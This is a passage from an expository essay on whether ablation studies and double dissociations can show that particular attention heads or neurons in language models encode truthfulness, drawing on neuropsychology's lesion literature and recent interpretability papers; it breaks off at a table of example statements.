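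Four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers, whose output every later layer uses, so a general role would not be surprising. But addition is a weak comparison, because GPT-2 cannot add, so removing heads cannot make it worse at addition. A better comparison for candidate truth heads would be a task the model does well but not perfectly, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

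### Truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ablation to study truth, but they removed individual neurons from MLPs and attention layers rather than whole heads. They gave six models 790 TruthfulQA questions, each with a true and a false answer labeled A and B in random order. On questions that a model answered correctly, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the letter of the true answer over that of the false one. They then set to zero the neurons that stood out on at least 40% of the questions.

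They then tested the damaged models on TruthfulQA, on TriviaQA converted to questions with two answer choices, and on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects with four answer choices per question. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Neurons removed | TruthfulQA accuracy | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | −3.4 | −7.3 |
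| OLMo 2, 7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Removing the same number of random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than one point in every model. Removing the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on other benchmarks and affected most TruthfulQA categories about equally, so Li, Cao and colleagues concluded that these neurons encode truthfulness in general.

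The random neurons are a weak control, however. Many neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt, whereas the selected ones had large estimated effects on the answer. Neurons from the same layers with similarly strong activity would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also adjusted the selection threshold for each model until they saw a "noticeable performance difference" and the model could still follow instructions. This favours finding a drop for the selected neurons. They selected neurons on one half of the data and tested them statistically on the other, but the advantage remains if they judged the performance difference on the same questions whose results they later reported.

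Many of the scores are also close to chance. With two answers in random order, a model that always replies "A" gets 50%, and four of the six damaged models scored between 49% and 50.1%. The ablation could have damaged their ability to separate true from false, to process the question or to choose between two letters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was already near 50% on TruthfulQA before the ablation, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. Its MMLU score fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which looks more like broad damage than a loss of truthfulness. Only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell well below 50% on TruthfulQA. It may have chosen false answers more often than true ones, or it may have often failed to reply with a letter and had those replies counted as wrong.

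The losses on TriviaQA and MMLU are weak evidence of generality because neither benchmark had a random-neuron control. All three benchmarks also ask the model to select the letter of a correct answer, so damaging neurons that help select letters would produce the same pattern. One could test this by asking the damaged models which of two options is longer, or which is false. A loss on the length question would suggest that the neurons have a general role in choosing options. If the models could still answer the length question but could no longer pick out the false answer, the neurons would be better candidates for carrying information about truth.

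Removing selected components can do more harm than removing well-matched random ones even if the selected components are not specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components did more harm than removing random ones of the same number and type. But removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those of another task, or 5.4 points more with a different selection method. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily, many consisted largely of MLPs, and they included a few heads with general-purpose roles. Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, which is one reason to work with neurons.

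Models also differ in how well they tolerate any damage. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads from models solving true-or-false logic problems. Removing the selected heads impaired Qwen3 much more than removing random others, but a Mistral model deteriorated sharply in both cases. Removal can still have specific effects, as in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, where removing the five math heads reduced the model's performance on a general measure by only about 1%.

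### Locating damage and locating a function

In 1874, the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that locating the damage that destroys speech is different from locating speech. A patient may stop speaking because the lesion has destroyed something that speech depends on, such as a connection between two areas. Similarly, a head in a language model might move the instruction to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" to the final token. Without that head, the model would stop giving verdicts, even though the head carried no information about whether the statement was true.

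Around 1960, the psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar argument about a radio. If removing a resistor makes the radio howl, the howl comes from the remaining circuit working in a way its designers never intended, so we should not conclude that the resistor's job was to suppress howling. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells a later version of this argument by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik and adds a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. The computers with display problems have damaged video cards, so the neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but still has no idea how the computer works. The example also shows that lesions can be informative when a part is built for one purpose, as a video card is.

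Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of removal on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari game console. They simulated the chip, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, though no transistor on the chip is built for a particular game. Each one belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and removing it stops the games that need that circuit. A neuroscientist who had only the removal results might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

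This is a problem for claims about truth heads even when the damage is selective. Suppose that removing a head ruins a model's ability to judge statements true or false but leaves translation and arithmetic intact. The head might still do something more basic, such as comparing the last word of a sentence with an earlier one, that matters for judging statements but not for the other two tasks. Jonas and Kording's experiment proves that selective damage can occur in a system with no part specialized for the task that fails. It does not prove that brains or language models work like this, since a chip's designers deliberately reuse a few standard circuits.

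### Activations outside the normal range

Gregory's howling radio has a close counterpart in language models. An ablated model may contain activations that no text would ever produce and that its training did not prepare it to handle. For example, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing a head in the last attention layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model could raise the score of the correct next word, even where the head had been helping to raise that score.

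The cause was the rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before the model computes its scores. When a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors before and after the ablation, and let $\mathrm{DE}$ be the head's direct effect, meaning the amount that its own output adds to the correct word's score. If no other component responds, the score (or logit) changes by

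$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so rescaling alone hides more than half of the head's contribution. For one Pythia head, on the tokens where it mattered most, zero ablation reduced the divisor every time, mean ablation 99% of the time and resample ablation 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason and suggest holding the divisor fixed.

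In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of language models and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They call the pattern of symptoms a "controlled stress test", which shows how a damaged model behaves rather than what the missing part normally does. Replacing the weights with their averages gave similar results, so the choice of zero does not explain their findings. But the general problem remains, because training never produced a model with averaged weights either.

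### Damage that spreads to intact parts

In 1914, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term diaschisis for a loss of function in an intact brain area connected to a damaged one. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, for example, blood flow and metabolism often fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which is uninjured but has lost much of its usual input. A neurologist who attributed all the patient's symptoms to the site of the stroke would credit that site with functions of the cerebellum.

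Removing a head can disturb later heads and MLPs in the same way. Suppose an early head marks which word is the subject of a sentence, and a later head uses the mark to look up facts about the subject. Without the early head, the later one attends to the wrong word, and the model's verdicts get worse. Rushing and Nanda call it "downstream breakage" when later components work less well after an ablation.

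Researchers can separate this damage from the head's own contribution far more easily in a model than in a brain. They can measure the head's direct effect on the output by removing it and holding every later component at the value it had in the intact run. If they let the later components respond, they measure the total effect, which differs from the direct effect because those components change. A small direct effect is no evidence against a truth head in an early or middle layer, because its information would normally have to pass through later components to influence the verdict. But if most of the loss comes from later components, researchers need to identify which of them failed and what input they were missing.

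### Later layers that compensate

A language model can compensate for a removed part within a single run, without any learning. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. Later attention layers often raised the original answer's score more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the score that the layer had contributed. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and that had earlier been proposed as the reason models learn to compensate.

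Rushing and Nanda found compensation for single heads in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is

$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rescaling could make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the researchers considered this a rough estimate. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

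Ahmad and colleagues tested four models on statements like those used to find truth heads, with a prompt asking whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of its preference for the correct verdict. Many later neurons and similar small units reduced that preference, even in the intact model. Suppose the main neuron adds 4 to the margin between "true" and "false", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the main neuron also removes the later neuron's response, so the margin falls by only 2 instead of 4. The later neuron seems to have compensated for the removal, but it has only stopped subtracting because the signal it responded to is gone.

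To test this account, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. A backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas an opposing unit should respond in proportion at every level. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 passing it on. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects at other doses fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked, probably because they replaced activations with those from a matched statement rather than with zero.

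Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the main neurons in this study as the places where true and false statements separated most sharply. These neurons also strongly influence the model's verdict, which is encouraging for probing. But the main neuron in Llama directly raises the scores of words such as "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false". Ahmad and colleagues also used only pairs of statements that the model had judged correctly, so the truth, the prescribed answer and the model's own answer always matched. These neurons may therefore represent the verdict the model is about to give.

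### Why a missing deficit does not prove a head idle

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because other heads may compensate for the ones removed. The best-studied case concerns sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for copying the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads together with these backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

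Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup head from a useless one. Suppose that head A writes the correct verdict, head B writes it only if A has not, and head C never writes anything. Removing B or C from the intact model has no effect. Once A is removed, the model depends entirely on B, and removing C still has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing a candidate head grows after the main heads are removed. In GPT-2, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

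Gong and colleagues describe backup heads that are dormant until the main heads fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test had been opposing the signal all along. Both accounts imply that removing a main head understates its contribution. Both groups also treat compensation as a response to the specific missing signal. In support of this, Gong and colleagues found that removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a vision model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size but unrelated content.

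A head can also seem unnecessary because several others carry the same information. *HalluTracer* (2026) used probes on attention heads to predict whether a model's answer would be truthful. Probes on one random head per layer did almost as well as probes on the best head in each layer. If the model uses this information at all, it could probably lose any one of these heads without much harm.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) demonstrates how large the difference between removing one head and removing several can be. Its experiments removed four heads from the first layer of a trained transformer:

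| Heads removed | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four matched control heads | 84.7% |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by a combined 36.6 percentage points, but removing them all together lowered it by 69.2. Someone who tested only head 3 would have dismissed it. The control heads make the result more convincing, because removing them harmed the model's general text prediction nearly as much as removing the candidate heads did, but didn't reduce accuracy on the task.

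Damage may be even harder to detect in larger models. Roll and colleagues produced many symptoms of aphasia in models with about 1 billion parameters by damaging a single layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and clear ones appeared only after damage to several layers at once. The absence of symptoms after ablating one layer therefore doesn't show that the layer does nothing.

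Researchers who find no deficit after removing a candidate truth head should therefore remove it together with other candidates. They cannot try every combination, since the 1,024 heads of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already form 523,776 pairs. They can start with heads whose outputs give similar probe scores, or measure which heads gain importance after the first removal. Removing more heads also does more general damage, so researchers should compare each set with control sets of the same size. If removing even large sets of candidates lowers performance on a sensitive measure no more than removing the controls does, the claim that the model relies on those heads becomes much less plausible. For further evidence, researchers can restore a removed head's output and check whether the verdicts recover.

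### The case for lesion evidence

Neurologists have learned a great deal from lesions despite these objections. In lesion-symptom mapping, researchers record the location of the damage in many patients and look for places where damage regularly goes with a particular symptom. Fridriksson and colleagues, who have patented a method of this kind, point to models that use the location of the damage to explain more than 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term aphasia. Large studies have also repeatedly linked the sounds of words, their meanings, grammar and fluency to different areas of the brain.

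This record is good evidence against the suggestion that lesions produce only arbitrary effects. If they did, the location of the damage would not predict a patient's symptoms so well. The record does not fully rule out Jackson's objection, because cutting a cable that always carries speech signals would also produce a regular deficit. The 60% figure may also partly reflect the size of the lesions, since maps of the damage show how much tissue is missing as well as where.

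Lesion-symptom mapping depends on comparing many patients with different patterns of damage. A similar study of truth heads would remove hundreds of different sets of heads and use the results to predict the effect of removing new sets. If knowing whether a set included candidate truth heads predicted how much the model's true-or-false verdicts worsened better than knowing the number of heads and their layers, that would be much stronger evidence than a single ablation. Repeating the study in several separately trained models would show whether the conclusions hold for more than one.

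Such a study would still depend on a good choice of task. Fridriksson and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept their MMLU scores after losing 40% of their layers, while their predictions of new text became worse with every layer removed. Jonas and Kording think that lesions to their chip could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. A true-or-false question is closer to a game than to a single operation. The model has to read the statement, recall a fact, compare the two, handle any negation and produce the right word, and a head could be necessary for any of these steps.

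## Looking for a double dissociation

Removing a set of candidate truth heads might make a model much worse at telling true statements from false ones but hardly affect its judgement of which statements sound plausible. This could happen because the heads matter for truth in particular, or because the model uses them for both judgements and judging truth is harder. Since the 1950s, neuropsychologists have dealt with this problem by looking for a second lesion that impairs the other task but largely spares the first.

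### Why one selective deficit is weak evidence

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show how a single lesion can mislead. Davies's *Double Dissociation* recounts that the rats had serious trouble with a complex maze once a lesion had destroyed more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the lesion was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore impair one skill and spare the other, even if both depended on the same tissue.

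In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber applied this reasoning to the temporal lobes. Damage there impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might be specialized for vision, or they might serve both senses, with vision more easily disturbed. To decide between these, Teuber looked for damage elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision. If vision were only more easily disturbed, no lesion should impair touch alone. Teuber called the two results together a double dissociation.

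Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic double dissociation between two patients with reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every nonword (a made-up but pronounceable string such as "slint"), but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest nonwords. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients. WB's case by itself might mean that nonwords are harder to read than words, but KT read nonwords perfectly and failed on about half of the irregular words.

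Many researchers concluded that people have two routes from print to speech. One looks up whole words, which is necessary for reading "pint", and the other applies rules for turning letters into sounds, which is necessary for reading "slint". Damage to the first route would cause KT's problems, and damage to the second would cause WB's.

Another pair of patients overturned a theory of memory. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Davies reports that Shallice at first thought this was "theoretically impossible". KF's long-term memory could not have depended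 on the short-term store he had lost.

### What a single resource cannot do

Two deficits that look opposite can still come from one shared resource, so the definition of a double dissociation needs care. Suppose researchers remove two sets of heads, A and B, and measure how far the log-odds of the correct answer fall on a truth task and a plausibility task. The table gives two possible results, with invented numbers.

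| | Loss on truth | Loss on plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| First result, A removed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| First result, B removed | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second result, A removed | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Second result, B removed | 0.3 | 1.1 |

In the first result, removing each set seems to cause a different deficit. Removing A lowers performance more on truth than on plausibility, and removing B lowers it more on plausibility than on truth. But removing A does more harm than removing B on both tasks. The two tasks could therefore depend on the same resource, which removing B damages mildly and removing A damages severely. Mild damage would lower performance by 0.3 on truth and 0.5 on plausibility, and severe damage would lower it by 1.6 and 1.0. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact.

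The second result is a true crossover, because removing A does more harm to truth judgements and removing B does more harm to plausibility judgements. One shared resource cannot produce this if more of the resource never makes either task worse. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, give a short proof for measures of visual awareness, and it works equally well here. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the amounts of the resource left after removing A and B, and let $f(r)$ and $g(r)$ be performance on truth and plausibility. A crossover means that

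$$f(r_A) < f(r_B) \quad \text{and} \quad g(r_A) > g(r_B)$$

Since $f$ never falls as $r$ rises, the first inequality requires $r_A < r_B$ and the second requires $r_A > r_B$. These cannot both hold, so performance on the two tasks must depend on more than one quantity.

The comparison that matters is therefore between the two sets of heads on the same task. It also doesn't require the tasks to share a scale. Comparing a loss of 1.6 on truth with a loss of 1.0 on plausibility assumes that a unit means the same on both, and a different scoring rule could reverse the order. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) had a similar problem when it removed attention heads and layers one at a time to see whether each mattered more for a model's comprehension or its production of language. The paper withdraws its index for individual components because the index depends on how the two abilities are scaled.

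John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that the proof depends on the direction of the effects. A single process could produce a crossover if strengthening it helped one task and hindered the other. They therefore asked for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which performance on the two tasks changes in the same direction across one pair of conditions and in opposite directions across another. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain that this pattern rules out a single process even if we don't know whether that process helps or hinders each task, provided the direction of its effect on each task never changes.

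The second result in the table already meets this standard if we count the intact model as a condition. Removing B lowers both scores, while switching from removing B to removing A raises one score and lowers the other. This works only if at least one of the two ablations clearly lowers both scores. If A affected only truth and B affected only plausibility, we would need another condition, such as removing A and B together, to show a reversed association.

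The remaining assumption, that the direction never changes, is not always safe for language models. Suppose that a head's signal of strength $p$ helps the verdict, while later units that respond to the signal oppose it by $p^2$. The net help is

$$p - p^2$$

which grows until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then shrinks. Weakening a strong signal would at first improve the verdict. Kadlec and van Rooij use this formula to show that two processes can produce a reversed association even when one of them completely determines the other, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner had claimed. Rushing and Nanda found that models sometimes did better without a head, so researchers should check how performance changes as they weaken a set of heads in steps.

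### Crossovers without separate systems

Ruling out a single resource still leaves many possibilities besides two separate systems. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines a doctor who knows nothing about anatomy and has two patients. One is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and the other is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The doctor might conclude that the body has separate systems for digesting the two foods, when the same system digests both, apart from minor chemical differences. Similarly, a model could use nearly identical machinery to judge truth and plausibility, with a few heads that serve only one task.

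A double dissociation can arise even between parts that both tasks normally use. In Chater's other example, a person stands up to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit, and uses the right hand for both. Injuring the right hand ruins the writing, but the person can still pick fruit with the left. Injuring the legs ruins the fruit-picking, but the person can still write sitting down. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a different fallback. Language models also have fallbacks, since later heads often compensate for the ones researchers remove. Removing two sets of heads could therefore produce a crossover because one set has backups on the truth task and the other has backups on the plausibility task.

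In 1995, David Plaut demonstrated a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words in a trained neural network with no separate module for either. He was modelling two patients. CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's network learned to read 40 words by converting spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. Connections from the spelling units gave a first approximation of a word's meaning, which "clean-up" units then refined. All the connections took part in reading both kinds of word.

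Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. This happened because concrete words had more features of meaning in this network and so benefited more from the clean-up, while abstract words depended more on the first approximation.

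Bullinaria replies that Plaut's two lesion sites do different jobs, so damaging them should have different effects. Bullinaria thinks the only disagreement is about whether to call the sites modules, and that researchers should avoid the word. That settles the dispute about Plaut's network, but it also shows how little we can learn from a crossover about what each part does, since nobody would say that the clean-up units encode concreteness. If some heads in a language model produce a quick first guess about a statement and others refine it by recalling details, removing the refining heads might mainly harm truth judgements. The refining heads would then look like truth heads even if their job was to recall facts.

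*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study of systematic damage to a simple electrical system. It argues that double dissociations in an arbitrary modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

### Random damage and small networks

Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett made a different objection in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000). They damaged a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and found apparent double dissociations. Random damage produces a bell curve of outcomes, and networks at opposite tails can look like patients with opposite deficits. Neuropsychologists are especially prone to this problem because the most extreme patients become the most famous.

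Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow later measured how often this happens. They trained a single-route network to form noun plurals and verb past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They called a skill intact if it kept at least 95% of its original level, and impaired if it fell to 50% or less. By this strict standard, 126 copies had intact regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and only one copy had the reverse pattern.

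These figures support both sides of the argument. If we draw two damaged copies at random, the chance that they form a double dissociation is

$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

Two lesions chosen in advance would almost never produce a double dissociation in this network by luck, but a search through all 13,720 copies for the best pair would find 126. A double dissociation between two sets of heads is therefore much stronger evidence if the researchers chose the sets before measuring the damage.

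John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that many double dissociations in simulations were artefacts of small networks. In a small network, one unit can contribute more to an output than all the others combined, so it behaves like a module of its own, and deleting it has large and erratic effects. In one comparison, many connections in a network with 30 hidden units made contributions larger than the total they fed into, but very few did in a network with 100. As Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only a one-way effect in which damage impaired irregular items sooner than regular ones.

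Bullinaria later found an exception. A network with 100 hidden units learned regular items and irregular items that appeared about 30 times as often. Regularity and frequency both protect items from damage, but at different rates. By choosing this frequency carefully and comparing removing units with removing connections, Bullinaria obtained a crossover in a fully distributed network, but only at particular levels of damage. Researchers studying truth heads should therefore use the same kind of ablation on both sets and test more than one level of damage.

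The worry about size applies differently to language models. A small network is a poor stand-in for a brain if its results depend on one unit. Here the language model is itself the object of study, so if one head has an outsized influence on its verdicts, that is part of how the model works. Size also doesn't guarantee that computation is widely distributed, since Ahmad and colleagues traced more than half of a model's preference for the correct verdict to one or two neurons.

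Davies accepts that a double dissociation proves nothing about separate systems, but regards this as normal for scientific evidence. Researchers infer separate systems because they are the best available explanation, and simulations like Plaut's are useful because they add serious competitors. Bayes' theorem describes how a double dissociation $D$ should shift the balance between a two-system theory $T_2$ and a one-system theory $T_1$:

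$$\frac{\Pr(T_2 \mid D)}{\Pr(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{\Pr(D \mid T_2)}{\Pr(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{\Pr(T_2)}{\Pr(T_1)}$$

Suppose other evidence favours one system over two by 20 to 1, and a double dissociation is ten times as likely if there are two systems. Finding a double dissociation would reduce the odds in favour of a single system to 2 to 1, which is a large change but does not settle the question.

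Davies's view is the most convincing. The critics have shown that no rule lets us infer separate systems from a crossover, but a crossover does rule out the simplest rival explanation, a single shared resource. Evidence for truth heads should therefore include at least a crossover.

### Dissociations in language models

Some recent work still relies on one-way dissociations. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) selects heads that find information in a long prompt. It removes them and calculates a dissociation score:

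$$DS = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is performance on retrieving information from the prompt, $P$ is performance on tasks that need no retrieval, such as naming the country Paris belongs to, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. The score was high because retrieval collapsed while the other abilities stayed near their original level. The paper concludes that the heads are specific to retrieval, but finding an indirectly worded fact in a long text may be easier to disrupt than naming the country of a famous city. Finding a second set of heads that, when disabled, impaired factual recall but spared retrieval would rule out this explanation.

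*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) does report effects in both directions. It disabled components that seemed specialized for recalling facts, then components that seemed specialized for solving linguistic puzzles:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

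This is a true crossover, and disrupting either set harms the other task hardly more than disrupting random components does. The result is good evidence against a single shared resource. It is weaker evidence that the difference is between recall and reasoning, because factual questions and linguistic puzzles also differ in wording, length and the kind of answer they need.

The kind of mistake a model makes when heads are removed can also help to tell two functions apart. *Translation Heads* (2026) removed 1% of the heads in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that was translating from English into French. The model mixed French with English and other languages when it lost its "language heads". When it lost its "translation heads" instead, it kept to French but left things out or lost part of the meaning. These errors fit the proposed functions much better than a general loss of quality would,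 but they come from illustrative examples.

A dissociation found in one model may not hold in another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a word, a division that resembles the two routes for reading. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, removing the token-copying heads did not affect accuracy at giving synonyms, though that accuracy was already low. In a Pythia model of similar size, removing such heads also made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms. In an OLMo 2 model, removing the meaning-copying heads made the model worse at copying nonsense tokens. The two kinds of head seem to overlap more in some models than in others.

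In the broadest comparison so far, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether language models separate language from thought, as many neuroscientists believe the brain does. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks tested whether a model gets the form of language right, for example by following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". Their functional tasks, such as naming the capital of France, required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation.

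For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task almost by itself. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from a different input that calls for a different answer, and measured how much of the model's performance survived. If $m$ is the performance of the full model, $m_C$ that of the circuit and $m_\emptyset$ that of the model when everything is replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

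$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

They took the smallest circuit they could find with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas an ordinary ablation tests only whether the removed part is necessary.

The circuits did not fall into two groups when compared by their connections. For each pair of circuits, Hanna and colleagues divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Most shared connections involved MLPs, and every circuit included every MLP.

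A second measure, each circuit's faithfulness when run on the other tasks, gave a different result. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit from one group ran a task from the other. Grouping tasks by which circuits performed them best put all the formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones.

Hanna and colleagues consider this evidence of an emerging separation. The separation is weak, because a circuit typically recovered little more than a tenth of the performance on another task, even on one in its own group. The contrast between the two measures still matters for truth heads, because two sets of heads could share few members and do similar work. Comparing lists of heads therefore can't replace measuring what the heads do on each task.

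*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides another reason not to rely on overlap between sets of heads. It looked for sets of heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble a chosen type of aphasia, on one task about Cinderella and another about a sandwich. For seven pairs of sets, the two tasks had some heads in common. Removing only the shared heads never produced the intended impairment on either task. Removing both sets together produced it on both tasks in only one case, with 23 heads in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Heads shared by two tasks are therefore not necessarily the core of the ability, and heads in the top ten for both city statements and arithmetic might likewise do little on their own.

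### When performance falls but the information remains

A lesion can also separate performance from the information that seems necessary for it. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues found such a case in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, 2026). The model had to complete sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, with words or symbols in place of the letters. Some heads, which the researchers call repetition heads, attended mainly to the repeated items. Other heads, in later layers on average, represented the abstract pattern similarly whether the sequence used English words, German words or symbols.

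When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads, the model's accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier that read the outputs of the later pattern heads still identified the pattern 100% of the time. This suggests that the later heads did not depend on the repetition heads for the pattern, even though repetition heads tended to occur in the same layers as the pattern heads and to score well on the measure of pattern representation themselves.

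A score of 100% doesn't rule out some loss, since a pattern can become fainter and still be easy to identify. But Pinier and colleagues also measured how closely the later heads' outputs followed the pattern across languages and symbols, and this did not fall either. The repetition heads therefore helped the model answer but were not the source of the pattern information they measured. This is a one-way dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an ablation that removes the pattern information but leaves accuracy intact.

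Researchers could make the same check after removing candidate truth heads. They would train new probes on later layers of the damaged model, using statements that rule out the rival properties. If these probes still separated true from false statements but the model's verdicts had become much worse, the removed heads would not be the only source of the information. They might instead help the model produce its verdicts, for example by carrying the result to the final token.

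### A test for candidate truth heads

A double dissociation between truth and plausibility would be a demanding test of candidate truth heads. No one appears to have published such a test as of December 2026. The recall and reasoning experiment has the closest design. Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments produced selective failures in probes rather than in the model's own judgements.

The test needs statements on which truth and plausibility come apart:

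| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The capital of France is Paris" | "Scotland's national animal is the unicorn" |
| False | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | "The capital of Australia is Cairo" |

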